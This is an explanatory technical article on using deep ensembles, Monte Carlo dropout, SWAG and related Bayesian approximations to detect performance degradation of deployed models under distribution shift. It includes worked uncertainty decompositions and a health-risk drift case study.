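# Deep ensembles and Bayesian approximations as signals of deployment degradation

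## What are these methods supposed to detect, and what do they measure?

Deep ensembles and Bayesian approximations estimate how far to trust a neural network's output. Both produce several predictions for each input, whereas an ordinary classifier produces one. A deep ensemble consists of networks of the same design, trained separately on the same data from different random starting points. A Bayesian approximation treats some or all of a network's weights as uncertain and samples several versions of the network. Each network or sampled version is a *member*, and differences between the members' predictions are called *disagreement*. Engineers watch disagreement and the uncertainty of the averaged prediction for signs that a model in use has begun to make more mistakes. Such a warning is most valuable where the correct answers, called labels, arrive late or never.

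The US Veterans Health Administration's Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score estimates the chance that a patient will be hospitalized or die within 90 days, so a score from December can't be fully checked until March. The agency deployed version 2.5 in January 2019 and uses it to score more than 5 million veterans. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, applied the deployed formula to records from 2016 onwards and compared the scores with what happened. Among patients in the top tenth for risk, 18.3% of those scored in 2016 were hospitalized or died, compared with 14.3% of those scored in 2020. The change corresponded to 18,288 additional false positives.

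Overall accuracy, calculated from the study's true positives and true negatives, was 89.9% in both years, because most veterans were at low risk and the algorithm correctly left them unflagged. The algorithm always flags the top tenth of scores, and it caught about 48% of the eventual cases in both years. But cases fell from 3.8% of veterans to 3.0%, so the same number of flags contained fewer of them. Kolla and colleagues also found pronounced changes in 19 input variables, including office visits, telehealth use and hospital stays. Most of these changes came with the Covid-19 pandemic, and no performance measure drifted significantly from 2016 to 2018.

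The CAN score is a plain logistic regression, not an ensemble, but many deployed models have the same delay in getting labels. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, mention fraud, which a later chargeback may confirm, and loan default, which shows only months after the lending decision. An alarm that waits for such labels may come too late to help. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested a label-based alarm on a simulated mental-health classifier, setting it to go off when precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell by more than 5%. The alarm fired soon after degradation began when labels were instant, but it never fired within the simulated period when they were delayed by months to years, as is realistic in that field. Monitoring the 22 input features did not solve the problem, because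 sporadic alerts appeared even before the drift began and did not track its size.

### Kinds of shift

A *distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The usual terms classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution P(x, y) of inputs x and labels y changes. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) gives medical examples of each type.

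Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the relation between input and label, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, when a hospital buys a scanner from a different manufacturer, the images look different but the same tissue still gets the same diagnosis.

Under *label shift*, also called prevalence shift, the class frequencies P(y) change but the appearance of each class, P(x | y), does not. An epidemic causes label shift if the disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. The best prediction for a given patient can then change a lot. For example, if a symptom occurs in 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it, a patient with the symptom has about a 7% chance of having the disease when 1% of patients have it, and a 47% chance when 10% do.

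*Concept shift* is a change in the correct y for a given x. After 2020, for example, radiologists might label a pattern of patchy opacity on a chest X-ray as Covid-19 pneumonia when they would once have labelled it bacterial pneumonia. Different kinds of shift often occur together, as they did for the CAN score, where both the inputs and the prevalence of the outcome changed.

None of the three names says whether the model suffers. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, construct a covariate shift that does no damage: points in a square drift towards one corner, but the curve separating the classes stays put, and a model that has learned the curve still classifies well. They construct a harmless label shift too, in which one of two well-separated clouds of points shrinks from 70% of the data to 30%. Their proposal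 is to sort shifts by consequence. With R_S for the model's expected loss on the original data, R_T for its expected loss in use and ε for a tolerance chosen in advance, a shift is harmful when

$$R_T > R_S + \varepsilon$$

Whether a shift counts as harmful depends on the loss used to measure it. The CAN drift was harmless when measured by accuracy, but the clinicians who relied on its high-risk list received a worse list. Most work on disagreement measures harm by accuracy, and *harmful shift* here means a shift that lowers accuracy.

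The test that Podkopaev and Ramdas built needs some true labels, even if they come late. Without them, it is hard to tell what caused a change. Leest and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. Recorded listening may drop because customers are losing interest, which raises the cancellation rate, or because a failed database join has filled missing values with zeros while customers behave as before. The recorded inputs can look much alike in both cases. Importance weighting, a standard method for estimating performance without new labels, gives more weight to old labelled records that resemble the new inputs. In simulations, it estimated the model's F1 score (a combination of precision and the share of true cases found) with an average error of 0.01 when behaviour had changed. When the join had failed, its error was 0.16,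 worse than the 0.09 from assuming no change.

Ensembles have the same limit. Disagreement depends only on the recorded inputs and the members' weights, so a pure concept shift, in which P(x) stays fixed, does not change its distribution. At best, disagreement can reveal a drop in performance that comes with a change in the recorded inputs.

### From several predictions to one number

Take M members and C classes, and let p_m(c) be the probability that member m gives to class c for some input. The ensemble's own prediction is the average:

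$$\bar p(c) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(c)$$

The uncertainty of any one prediction p is commonly its entropy,

$$H[p] = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

which is zero when all the probability sits on one class and reaches its maximum, ln C, when every class is equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. *Predictive entropy*, or total uncertainty, is the entropy of the averaged prediction, H[p̄]. *Average member entropy* is the mean of the members' own entropies:

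$$\bar H = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]$$

*Mutual information* measures how far the members differ from their average. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write it as the mean Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions, from each member to the ensemble:

$$I = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_m(c)\,\ln\frac{p_m(c)}{\bar p(c)}$$

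Splitting the logarithm gives two sums. The part with ln p_m(c) is the average member entropy with a minus sign. In the part with ln p̄(c), the logarithm does not depend on m, so averaging over the members turns p_m(c) into p̄(c) and leaves the predictive entropy. Hence I = H[p̄] − H̄, or

$$H[\bar p] = \bar H + I$$

Total uncertainty is the average uncertainty of the members plus the disagreement among them. This disagreement is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so the total is never smaller than the average, and the two are equal only when all members make the same prediction.

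A parallel identity holds for variance. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, sum the variance of the members' probabilities over the classes,

$$V = \sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(p_m(c)-\bar p(c)\bigr)^2$$

and replace entropy with the quadratic uncertainty 1 − Σ p(c)². The total again equals the members' average plus the disagreement term. The simplest measure of all ignores probabilities. For two members i and j and a set of n inputs, the *disagreement rate* is the share of inputs on which their top classes differ:

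$$D_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\arg\max_c\, p_i(c\mid x_k)\neq\arg\max_c\, p_j(c\mid x_k)\bigr]$$

For a larger ensemble, one averages this over all pairs.

An ensemble with two members and two classes shows how predictive entropy and mutual information differ. If both members assign probabilities of 50/50, the averaged prediction is also 50/50, with a predictive entropy of ln 2, or 0.693. Each member's entropy is also 0.693, so the mutual information is 0. If one member instead assigns 99/1 and the other 1/99, the average is still 50/50 and the predictive entropy is still 0.693. But each member's entropy is only −0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 = 0.056, and the remaining 0.637 is mutual information. An operator who sees only the predictive entropy cannot tell whether both members are uncertain or each is confident in a different class.

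| Members' predictions | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information | Variance | Same top class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 and 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 99/1 and 1/99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 | 0.480 | No |
| 60/40 and 40/60 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 | 0.020 | No |
| 99/1 and 99/1 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The disagreement rate counts the 60/40 pair, whose members differ only mildly, the same as the pair split between 99/1 and 1/99. Mutual information has the opposite weakness, because it is very low when members lean different ways but each is unsure. Every measure is low for the pair that agrees at 99/1, and would be just as low if both members were wrong.

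Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) note in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of classes or of ensemble members, whichever is smaller. With five members and 1,000 classes, the maximum is ln 5, about 1.61 nats, while predictive entropy can reach 6.91. The usual estimate of mutual information also tends to be too low when there are few members. A threshold tuned on five members is therefore not valid for ten.

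### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Most of the literature takes average member entropy to measure the *aleatoric* part of the total uncertainty and mutual information to measure the *epistemic* part. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as a photograph too blurred for anyone to read, and more training examples would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned but could in principle learn from more examples. The Bayesian argument is that if the members are a fair sample of the networks compatible with the training data, they should agree where the data determine the answer and differ elsewhere. Mutual information would then be the natural signal for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

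Researchers dispute this reading. Gillis and Trappenberg's survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), calls the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either depending on the model class and the features. Wimmer and colleagues (2023) tested mutual information against properties that an epistemic measure should have. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) summarizes one of the failures, which is that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance. With two classes, a very large ensemble whose members' predicted probabilities for one class are spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a mutual information of 0.193 nats. If half the members are instead certain of one class and half are certain of the other, mutual information is 0.693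 nats, although it is not obvious that this ensemble has more epistemic uncertainty.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) replies that such differences follow from the choice of scoring function, and that one particular choice yields mutual information. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) rejects the link between the epistemic part and the uncertainty that more data would remove. The arithmetic holds whichever side is right, and what matters for monitoring is whether the numbers rise when accuracy falls. For a similar reason, Xia and Bouganis avoid the terminology and refer only to diversity and average uncertainty. In their tests on large image datasets, average uncertainty varied much more than diversity and so dominated the total.

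### Scoring one input and raising an alarm on a batch

A measure of uncertainty can score a single input, so that a system can decline to answer or pass the case to a person. It can also be computed over a day's or a week's inputs to trigger an alarm about the model as a whole. Researchers judge these two uses by different criteria, and several of the terms overlap.

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. The result depends on the choice of bins. If a model stayed calibrated after a shift, its mean confidence on a new batch would equal its accuracy, and nobody would need a separate signal of degradation. But Gillis and Trappenberg warn that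 good calibration on the original data only weakly predicts behaviour under shift.

The common test for single inputs is detecting *out-of-distribution inputs*, which come from outside the training distribution and often belong to none of the classes the model was trained on. The score should be higher for them than for ordinary inputs. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one; 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. FPR95 is the share of the negative class wrongly identified as positive when the threshold is set to correctly identify 95% of the positive class. Papers differ on which class they treat as positive, so their FPR95 figures are not always comparable.

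A detector can have a good AUROC and a poor FPR95. When Xia and Bouganis used the entropy of a single ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to separate familiar images from photographs in the iNaturalist collection, the AUROC was 89.6% and the FPR95 was 59.2%. False flags are a bigger problem in deployment when out-of-distribution inputs are rare. If one input in 1,000 is out of distribution, a detector that catches 95% of such inputs and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones raises about 50 false flags for every true one.

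A batch alarm can detect changes far too small to see in any one input. If predictive entropy averages 0.30 on normal data with a standard deviation of 0.40, and a shift raises the average to 0.35, the increase is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in a single input. But the mean of 1,000 independent inputs has a standard error of about 0.013, so the same increase is nearly four standard errors. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) used this approach, applying statistical tests to compare a classifier's outputs on a batch of new data with its outputs on old data. They point out that such a procedure cannot decide whether any given sample is out of distribution. Dombrowski and colleagues explain that the remedies also differ, since an odd input is a reason to distrust one prediction, while drift is a reason to retrain or withdraw the model, and outliers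 can appear without drift.

In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) set their alarm threshold using normal data held back from training. They draw many batches from it and sample several versions of the classifier for each. For every batch, they record the highest rate at which any sampled version disagrees with the main model. In use, the alarm goes off when a new batch's highest disagreement rate exceeds a high quantile of the recorded values. With the 95th percentile, about 5% of batches from unchanged data will set it off.

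The *true-positive rate* of an alarm is the share of harmful shifts on which it fires, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of other cases on which it fires. False alarms accumulate over repeated tests, so a weekly test with a 5% false-positive rate gives one every 20 weeks on average and, if the batches are independent, has a 93% chance of giving at least one within a year. Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid this with a sequential test, which limits the probability of any false alarm, however long monitoring lasts. Systems that must restart after each alarm are evaluated by the average time to a false alarm and the average delay in detecting a real change.

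An alarm can also be false when the data have shifted but the model's performance has not degraded. The quantile rule does not prevent such alarms because its threshold is set on unshifted data, and Nguyen and colleagues guarantee a low rate of them only under further assumptions about the shift. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), monitors that treat every shift as degradation wear down operators' trust and can prompt unnecessary retraining.

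## How do deep ensembles, dropout and weight averaging produce several predictions?

Measuring disagreement requires at least two predictions for the same input. A deep ensemble gets them from separately trained networks, Monte Carlo dropout from repeated runs of one network, and SWAG from random draws around one network's weights. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which SWAG builds on, gives only one prediction. Networks from separate training runs can differ much more than networks from a single run, so the choice of method affects how much disagreement there is to monitor.

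### Deep ensembles

Researchers had long combined networks to gain accuracy. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, used the combination to estimate uncertainty. Their recipe is short:

1. Pick one network design and a number of members, M. They recommend five.
2. Give each member its own random starting weights.
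3. Train each member on the whole training set, in its own random order. The members never interact, so they can train in parallel.
4. For a new input, run all M members and average their probabilities with equal weight.

The training loss should be a proper scoring rule, meaning that it is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Most classifiers already train with one, cross-entropy, which is −ln p_m(y) for the correct class y. Suppose 70% of the inputs of a certain kind belong to class A. A member that gives A a probability of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.611 on them, and an overconfident member that gives 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.765.

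For regression, each member outputs a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m². With μ* for the average of the means, the variance of the ensemble is

$$\sigma_*^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2$$

This is the members' average noise estimate plus their disagreement, the same split that entropy gives for classifiers.

All members of a deep ensemble train on the same data. Random forests instead vary the data through bagging, in which each model trains on a random sample drawn with replacement. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and neural networks usually do better with more data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse, and that random starts and random data order gave enough variety. They also tested adversarial training, which adds copies of the examples that are slightly altered to raise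 the loss. It helped on some datasets, but less as the ensemble grew, and deep ensembles usually leave it out.

On ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, the error rate was 22.2% for one network, 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten, so most of the gain came from the first five. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) explains that proper losses are convex, so the loss of the averaged prediction is at most the members' average loss, and lower if the members differ.

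### Separate runs reach different functions

Training a logistic regression with a weight penalty leads to the same weights from any starting point, because its loss has a single minimum. A neural network's loss has many low regions, and training from different random starting points could lead to different ones. The resulting networks may still make the same predictions, since two sets of weights can compute the same function.

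In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) trained two small convolutional networks and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of images in ten classes. Snapshots from late in the same training run had similar weights and mostly predicted the same labels. Networks trained from different random starts had almost orthogonal weight vectors and disagreed on many more images. They also sampled networks around a single trained network by moving in random directions, applying dropout, or drawing from a diagonal or low-rank Gaussian fitted to the run's recent weights. The sampled networks often had weights far from the original's, but their predictions stayed close to its predictions.

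A weak network disagrees with a strong one simply because it makes more mistakes. To allow for this, Fort and colleagues divided the disagreement rate by the sampled network's error rate. Independent training runs still gave more diversity at a given accuracy than any sampling method. The gap widened on harder problems and with more powerful networks, and the ranking was the same for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

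They also worked out how much two classifiers would disagree if their mistakes were unrelated. Two such classifiers agree only when both are right, or when both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong class. With accuracies a and b and C classes, the expected disagreement rate is

$$1-ab-\frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{C-1}$$

Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate on ten classes would disagree on 18.9% of inputs if their mistakes were independent. Real, separately trained models disagreed less often, so their mistakes overlap.

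Separate runs also disagree more than samples from one run on unfamiliar inputs. Fort and colleagues gave one of the small CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers and measured the divergence among five samples from each method. It was 0.384 for independent runs, 0.155 for random directions, 0.153 for snapshots of one run, 0.087 for the low-rank Gaussian and 0.034 for the diagonal Gaussian. Independent runs disagreed 2.5 times as much as random directions, the best of the sampling methods, and 11 times as much as the diagonal Gaussian. The paper's formula adds up the five members' divergences instead of averaging them, so mutual information as defined above would be a fifth of each figure, but the ratios would be the same.

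The random start matters more than the order of the data, although both contribute. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) confirms that members with different starts and data orders reliably end in different basins (separate low regions of the loss). It also cites a finding by Frankle and colleagues (2020) that, after a certain point early in training, runs that branch off from the same network and see the data in different orders stay connected by a straight line of low loss. An engineer who branches several members off one partly trained network to save compute will therefore probably get members that differ much less than independent ones.

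### Why members should disagree far from the training data

The training loss depends only on a network's outputs at the training inputs. Every member has to fit the training data, and since networks compute fairly smooth functions, the members' outputs are also similar nearby. Further away, the data no longer determine the output, so a member's predictions depend on its architecture and initial weights.

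Suppose the training data are two points, y = 0 at x = 0 and y = 1 at x = 1. The function x + a·x(1 − x) fits both exactly for any value of a. If one ensemble member has a = 0.1 and another has a = −0.1, they predict 0.525 and 0.475 halfway between the points, but 3 and 7 at x = 5. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) make the general point that the solutions consistent with the data vary more the further one moves from the data.

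However, ensemble members don't have to disagree away from the training data. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that has never received a reward. An ensemble trained on its experience may learn to predict zero reward everywhere, including in places the agent has never visited. To prevent this, they add to each member a second random network that stays fixed, and train the member so that the sum of the two fits the data. The fixed networks differ from one another, which makes the members' predictions differ away from the data. The paper proves that, for linear models with Gaussian noise and suitable noise added to the training targets, this procedure draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior.

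In a classifier, the final softmax step turns raw scores into probabilities and can hide large differences between members. If one member scores class A 10 points above class B and another scores it 30 points above, both give A a probability above 99.99%, and their mutual information is practically zero.

The distance from the training data also has to be in the features that the networks use. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and showed it letters, and the members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. So the argument gives a reason to expect more disagreement on unfamiliar inputs, but doesn't guarantee it.

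### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that reduces overfitting. Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee (2019), in *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the output of a layer during training as

$$y=f(Wx)\circ m,\qquad m_i\sim\text{Bernoulli}(1-r)$$

where x is the layer's input, W its weights, f its activation function and m a random mask, which sets each unit to zero with probability r, the dropout rate. A layer of N units has 2^N possible masks. In ordinary use, the engineer switches the masks off and multiplies the outputs by 1 − r to compensate, so the network gives the same answer every time.

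Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout's random masks on at prediction time. For each input, one runs the network T times with new masks each time and averages the T predictions. These predictions serve as the ensemble members, so the same measures of disagreement apply. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 runs for their plots but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate.

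Their justification comes from variational inference. A Bayesian would like the posterior, which is the probability distribution over all the network's weights ω given the training data. It is intractable for a deep network, so one picks a simpler family of distributions q(ω) and finds the member of that family closest to the posterior. Gal and Ghahramani chose

$$W_i=M_i\cdot\mathrm{diag}(z_i),\qquad z_{ij}\sim\text{Bernoulli}(1-r)$$

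Here M_i is an ordinary weight matrix, and the random z_i sets some of its columns to zero. A draw from q is therefore the same thing as a network with a dropout mask. To bring q as close as possible to the posterior in Kullback-Leibler divergence, one minimizes

$$-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\ln p(y_n\mid x_n,\omega)\bigr]+\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\bigr)$$

where p(ω) is the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data. Estimating each expectation with a single random mask gives the usual dropout training loss. The remaining divergence becomes, approximately, the usual penalty on large weights, called weight decay. On this reading, anyone who has trained a network with dropout and weight decay has already fitted q, and running it with masks on draws samples from the fit.

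Strictly, the proof concerns the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a related probabilistic model, and assumes dropout before every layer of weights. In practice, people often use dropout before only some layers. Gal and Ghahramani's own digit classifier had it only before the last layer, and Bayesian last layers also limit the randomness to the end of the network. When Gal and Ghahramani rotated a handwritten 1 in steps, their classifier's prediction changed from 1 to 5 and then to 7. Near these changes, the ranges of scores for the competing digits overlapped.

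The dropout rate directly affects the spread. Consider one raw score in the last layer, with weights w_i, incoming activations a_i and the usual rescaling by 1/(1 − r). Its variance over random masks is

$$\frac{r}{1-r}\sum_i w_i^2a_i^2$$

For the same weights and activations, a dropout rate of 0.5 gives nine times the variance of a rate of 0.1, and a rate of 0 gives no disagreement. Training can partly offset the effect of the rate by finding different weights. Gal and Ghahramani saw almost no difference between rates of 0.1 and 0.2 after full training on a small regression problem.

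In *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*, Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025) attribute the poor calibration of Monte Carlo dropout largely to its dependence on the dropout rate. On a synthetic dataset, a search over settings combined with a new loss term cut the calibration error from 7.2% to 3.4% without changing accuracy. The new loss term alone cut it to 5.4%. The search also covered settings such as layer size, so the rest of the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the dropout rate.

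A deeper objection is that uncertainty due to a lack of data should shrink as data accumulate, but the spread from dropout need not. In a simple Bayesian model with one weight, all inputs equal to 1, and noise and prior variances of 1, the variance of the weight after n examples is 1/(n + 1), so it falls from 0.1 after nine examples to 0.01 after 99. Osband and colleagues prove that the spread from dropout does not change if every training example appears twice, or a thousand times. The dropout loss is an average over the data, so copying the dataset does not change the best weights. The dropout rate, which the engineer sets, also stays the same, so the distribution of outputs does not change.

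They admit that the case is somewhat contrived, because new data are rarely exact copies and usually change the weights. Gal and Ghahramani's derivation also depends on the number of examples N, since it requires weight decay proportional to 1/N when the other constants are fixed. But even then the dropout rate stays at the value the engineer chose. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues conclude that, unless the rate is tuned on the data, dropout makes more sense as an ensemble with shared weights than as an approximate posterior.

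Some variants of dropout try to fix this. Concrete dropout learns the dropout rate during training, but Osband and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee how fast the approximation improves. *Optimal Transport Dropout for Structured Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) reports a version whose spread shrank as training data increased in a test on simulated physical fields.

For monitoring, the objection means a small spread is poor evidence that the model has seen many similar inputs. The spread can still rise on strange inputs, because the activations a_i in the variance formula depend on the input. But *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, warns that dropout can misrepresent uncertainty especially far from the training data, where monitoring most depends on accurate estimates.

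### Stochastic weight averaging

Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, observed that ordinary training tends to stop near the edge of a broad region of good weights. Averaging several points from that region gives a network nearer its centre. SWA has these steps:

1. Train normally, for the full schedule or about three-quarters of it.
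2. Continue with a high constant learning rate, or one that repeatedly falls and jumps back up, so that the weights keep moving among good solutions.
3. Copy the weights after each epoch (one pass through the training data), or at each low point of the learning rate.
4. Average the n copies: θ_SWA = (1/n) Σ θ_i.
5. If the network uses batch normalization, which rescales activations with statistics gathered in training, pass over the training data once more to compute the statistics for the averaged weights.

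Ten epochs of SWA improved the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet by 0.8 percentage points. The extra work in training is negligible.

SWA returns one model, which gives one prediction per input, so there is no disagreement to measure. An engineer who deploys an SWA model can monitor its confidence or entropy, as with any single network.

Let f(θ) be the network's output on some input, and write the weights of each copy as θ_i = θ_SWA + δ_i. Since θ_SWA is the average of the θ_i, the δ_i add up to zero. If the copies are close together, f(θ_i) ≈ f(θ_SWA) + g·δ_i, where g is the gradient of f at θ_SWA. The g·δ_i cancel when averaged over the copies, so f(θ_SWA) is close to the average prediction of all n copies. SWA can therefore approximate an ensemble's average prediction with one model, but it discards the g·δ_i, which are the differences between the copies' predictions.

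The calculation works only for weights that are close together. Fort and colleagues cite earlier work finding that the straight line between two independently trained networks passes through a region of high loss, so averaging the weights of a deep ensemble's members would generally produce a poor model. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) traces weight averaging to work by Ruppert and Polyak around 1990 and describes later variants, such as averaging the latest copies in a rolling window. These variants also produce a single network, so they don't provide several predictions that could disagree.

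### SWAG and MultiSWAG

SWAG keeps the information about the spread of the weights that SWA discards. In *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) fit a Gaussian distribution to the weights that SWA visits and then draw networks from it. The Gaussian's mean is θ_SWA, and its covariance combines two estimates.

The diagonal estimate needs only a running average of each weight's square:

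$$\Sigma_{\text{diag}}=\mathrm{diag}\bigl(\overline{\theta^2}-\theta_{\text{SWA}}^2\bigr)$$

If a weight takes the values 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, its mean is 1.0, its mean square is 1.02 and its variance is 0.02. Sampling each weight using only its own mean and variance treats the weights as independent. If two weights move between (1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.2) so that their sum is always 2, independent samples would vary the sum and produce networks unlike any that training visited.

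The low-rank estimate captures such joint movements. After each epoch, SWAG stores the deviation D_i of the current weights from their running mean, and it keeps the last K deviations as the columns of a matrix D̂:

$$\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}=\frac{1}{K-1}\hat D\hat D^{\top}$$

A full covariance matrix for a network of a million weights would have a trillion entries, whereas D̂ with K = 20 has 20 million. Both estimates include the variance of the weights, so Maddox and colleagues add them and halve the result. To draw one network, they compute

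$$\tilde\theta=\theta_{\text{SWA}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2}z_1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,\hat D z_2$$

where z_1 and z_2 are vectors of independent standard normal numbers, one per weight in z_1 and one per stored deviation in z_2. They drew 30 networks, ran each on the input and averaged the predictions. A network with batch normalization needs new statistics for every draw, for which they used a random tenth of the training data on ImageNet.

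Maddox and colleagues compared SWAG with deep ensembles by negative log-likelihood, the average cross-entropy on test data, where lower is better. With a 164-layer network on CIFAR-100, one SWAG run scored 0.660, between an ensemble of three ordinary networks (0.692) and an ensemble of five (0.648). The score reflects accuracy and calibration but does not show how much the members disagree.

SWAG's samples will probably disagree less than independently trained networks, because they all lie around one solution. Fort and colleagues found that such Gaussian samples differed much less than independent runs. Their Gaussians came from the end of ordinary training, where the weights move little, so SWAG's samples may differ more than theirs did because SWAG uses a high learning rate. Maddox and colleagues also expect SWAG to underestimate the variance along most directions, because training moves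 the weights within a small subspace. The learning rate used while collecting weights also affects how widely the samples spread, so it needs to be chosen as carefully as the dropout rate.

MultiSWAG, which Wilson and Izmailov proposed, applies SWAG to several independent runs. *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) writes the result as an equal mixture of Gaussians, which for R runs is

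$$q(\theta)=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{k=1}^{R}\mathcal N\bigl(\theta;\hat\theta_k,\hat\Sigma_k\bigr)$$

Wilson and Izmailov drew 20 networks from each Gaussian. Training takes as long as for a deep ensemble of R networks, but five runs give 100 predictions per input. MultiSWAG gave better predictions than deep ensembles on heavily blurred images, and on mildly blurred ones when there were few runs. They also tested MultiSWA, which averages the predictions of the R SWA models and needs as much computation as a deep ensemble. It too did better than deep ensembles when there were few runs. But *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) finds that once ensembles are large enough, plain ones generally match or beat ensembles of Bayesian networks on ordinary test data. Sampling around each solution therefore seems most useful when a team can do only a few training runs.

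### Is a deep ensemble a Bayesian method?

A Bayesian prediction averages over every possible setting of the weights w, in proportion to its posterior probability given the data 𝒟:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal D)\,dw$$

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. They pointed out that Bayesian averaging assumes a single model is correct and spreads probability across several models only until the data identify that model, whereas an ensemble combines models to form a more powerful one.

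Wilson and Izmailov instead argue that a deep ensemble approximates the Bayesian average over the posterior. Ordinary training replaces the posterior with a single point, and an ensemble replaces it with several points in different basins. They argue that a good approximation needs networks that are probable and predict differently, not representative samples of the posterior, because a second network that makes the same predictions adds nothing. They also argue that members with the same architecture converge on one explanation as data accumulate, just as a posterior does. On a one-dimensional problem where they could compute the Bayesian answer almost exactly, an ensemble of 50 networks came closer to it than a standard variational method, which was extremely overconfident in the gaps between clusters of data. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) likewise treats the ensemble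 as an average of point masses at local peaks of the posterior.

The objection is that these points have the wrong weights. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) notes that ordinary ensemble training omits the random noise needed to sample the true posterior, so the members are not guaranteed to follow that distribution. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* adds that even an infinitely large ensemble would not converge to the posterior, because its members lie only at the peaks. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) notes that the peaks may have very different probabilities, while the ensemble counts its members equally. Suppose one peak holds 90% of the posterior and predicts a class with probability 0.9, and another holds 10% and predicts it with probability 0.1. The Bayesian prediction is 0.82, but an ensemble with one member at each peak gives 0.5.

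Other papers have tried to settle whether deep ensembles are Bayesian by widening the definition. *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) derives both ensembles and variational methods from one optimization problem over probability distributions. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) shows that a deep ensemble is exact Bayesian averaging if the prior is learned from the data. That prior consists of point masses, so it rules out all but a few networks. It makes the ensemble Bayesian in form, but few people would have chosen it to express what they believed before seeing the data.

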